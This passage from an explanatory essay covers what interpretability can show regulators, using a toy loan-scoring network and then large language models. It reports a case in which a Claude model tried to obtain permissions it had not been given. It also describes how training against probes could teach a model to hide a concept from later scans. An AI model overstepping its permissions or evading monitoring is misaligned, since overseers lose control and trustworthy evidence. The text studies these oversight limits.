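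The regulator would learn from a description of the activations that one neuron tracks the district. That is a reason to investigate, but a network can represent something without using it. Ablating the neuron would show that the network does use the district for the second applicant, whose score rises to 10 without the neuron. The first applicant's score wouldn't change, so a regulator who tested only applicants with a d of 3 or less would wrongly conclude that the district doesn't matter.

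The weights show that the penalty starts above 3 and grows by 2 points for each further unit, for every possible applicant, but not where the penalty came from. The network might have learned it from records of who failed to repay, or by copying loan officers who disliked certain districts. A regulator would need to look at the training data to decide whom to blame or to predict whether the next version will have the same fault.

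Nobody can supply the equivalent of that formula for a large language model. A regulator would mostly have descriptions of activations and the results of interventions on selected inputs. These can reveal a problem, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, and even a correct description can suggest the wrong remedy. Astral Codex Ten describes cases Anthropic studied in which its Claude Mythos Preview model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to get permissions it had not been given. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been contributing to thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

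A rule requiring companies to train such features away could also make the test unreliable. Amodei imagines developers using scans as doctors do, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment is working. Astral Codex Ten warns that if training penalises a model whenever a probe detects a concept, the model may learn to represent the concept differently. The next scan would then show no problem, whether or not the behaviour had changed.
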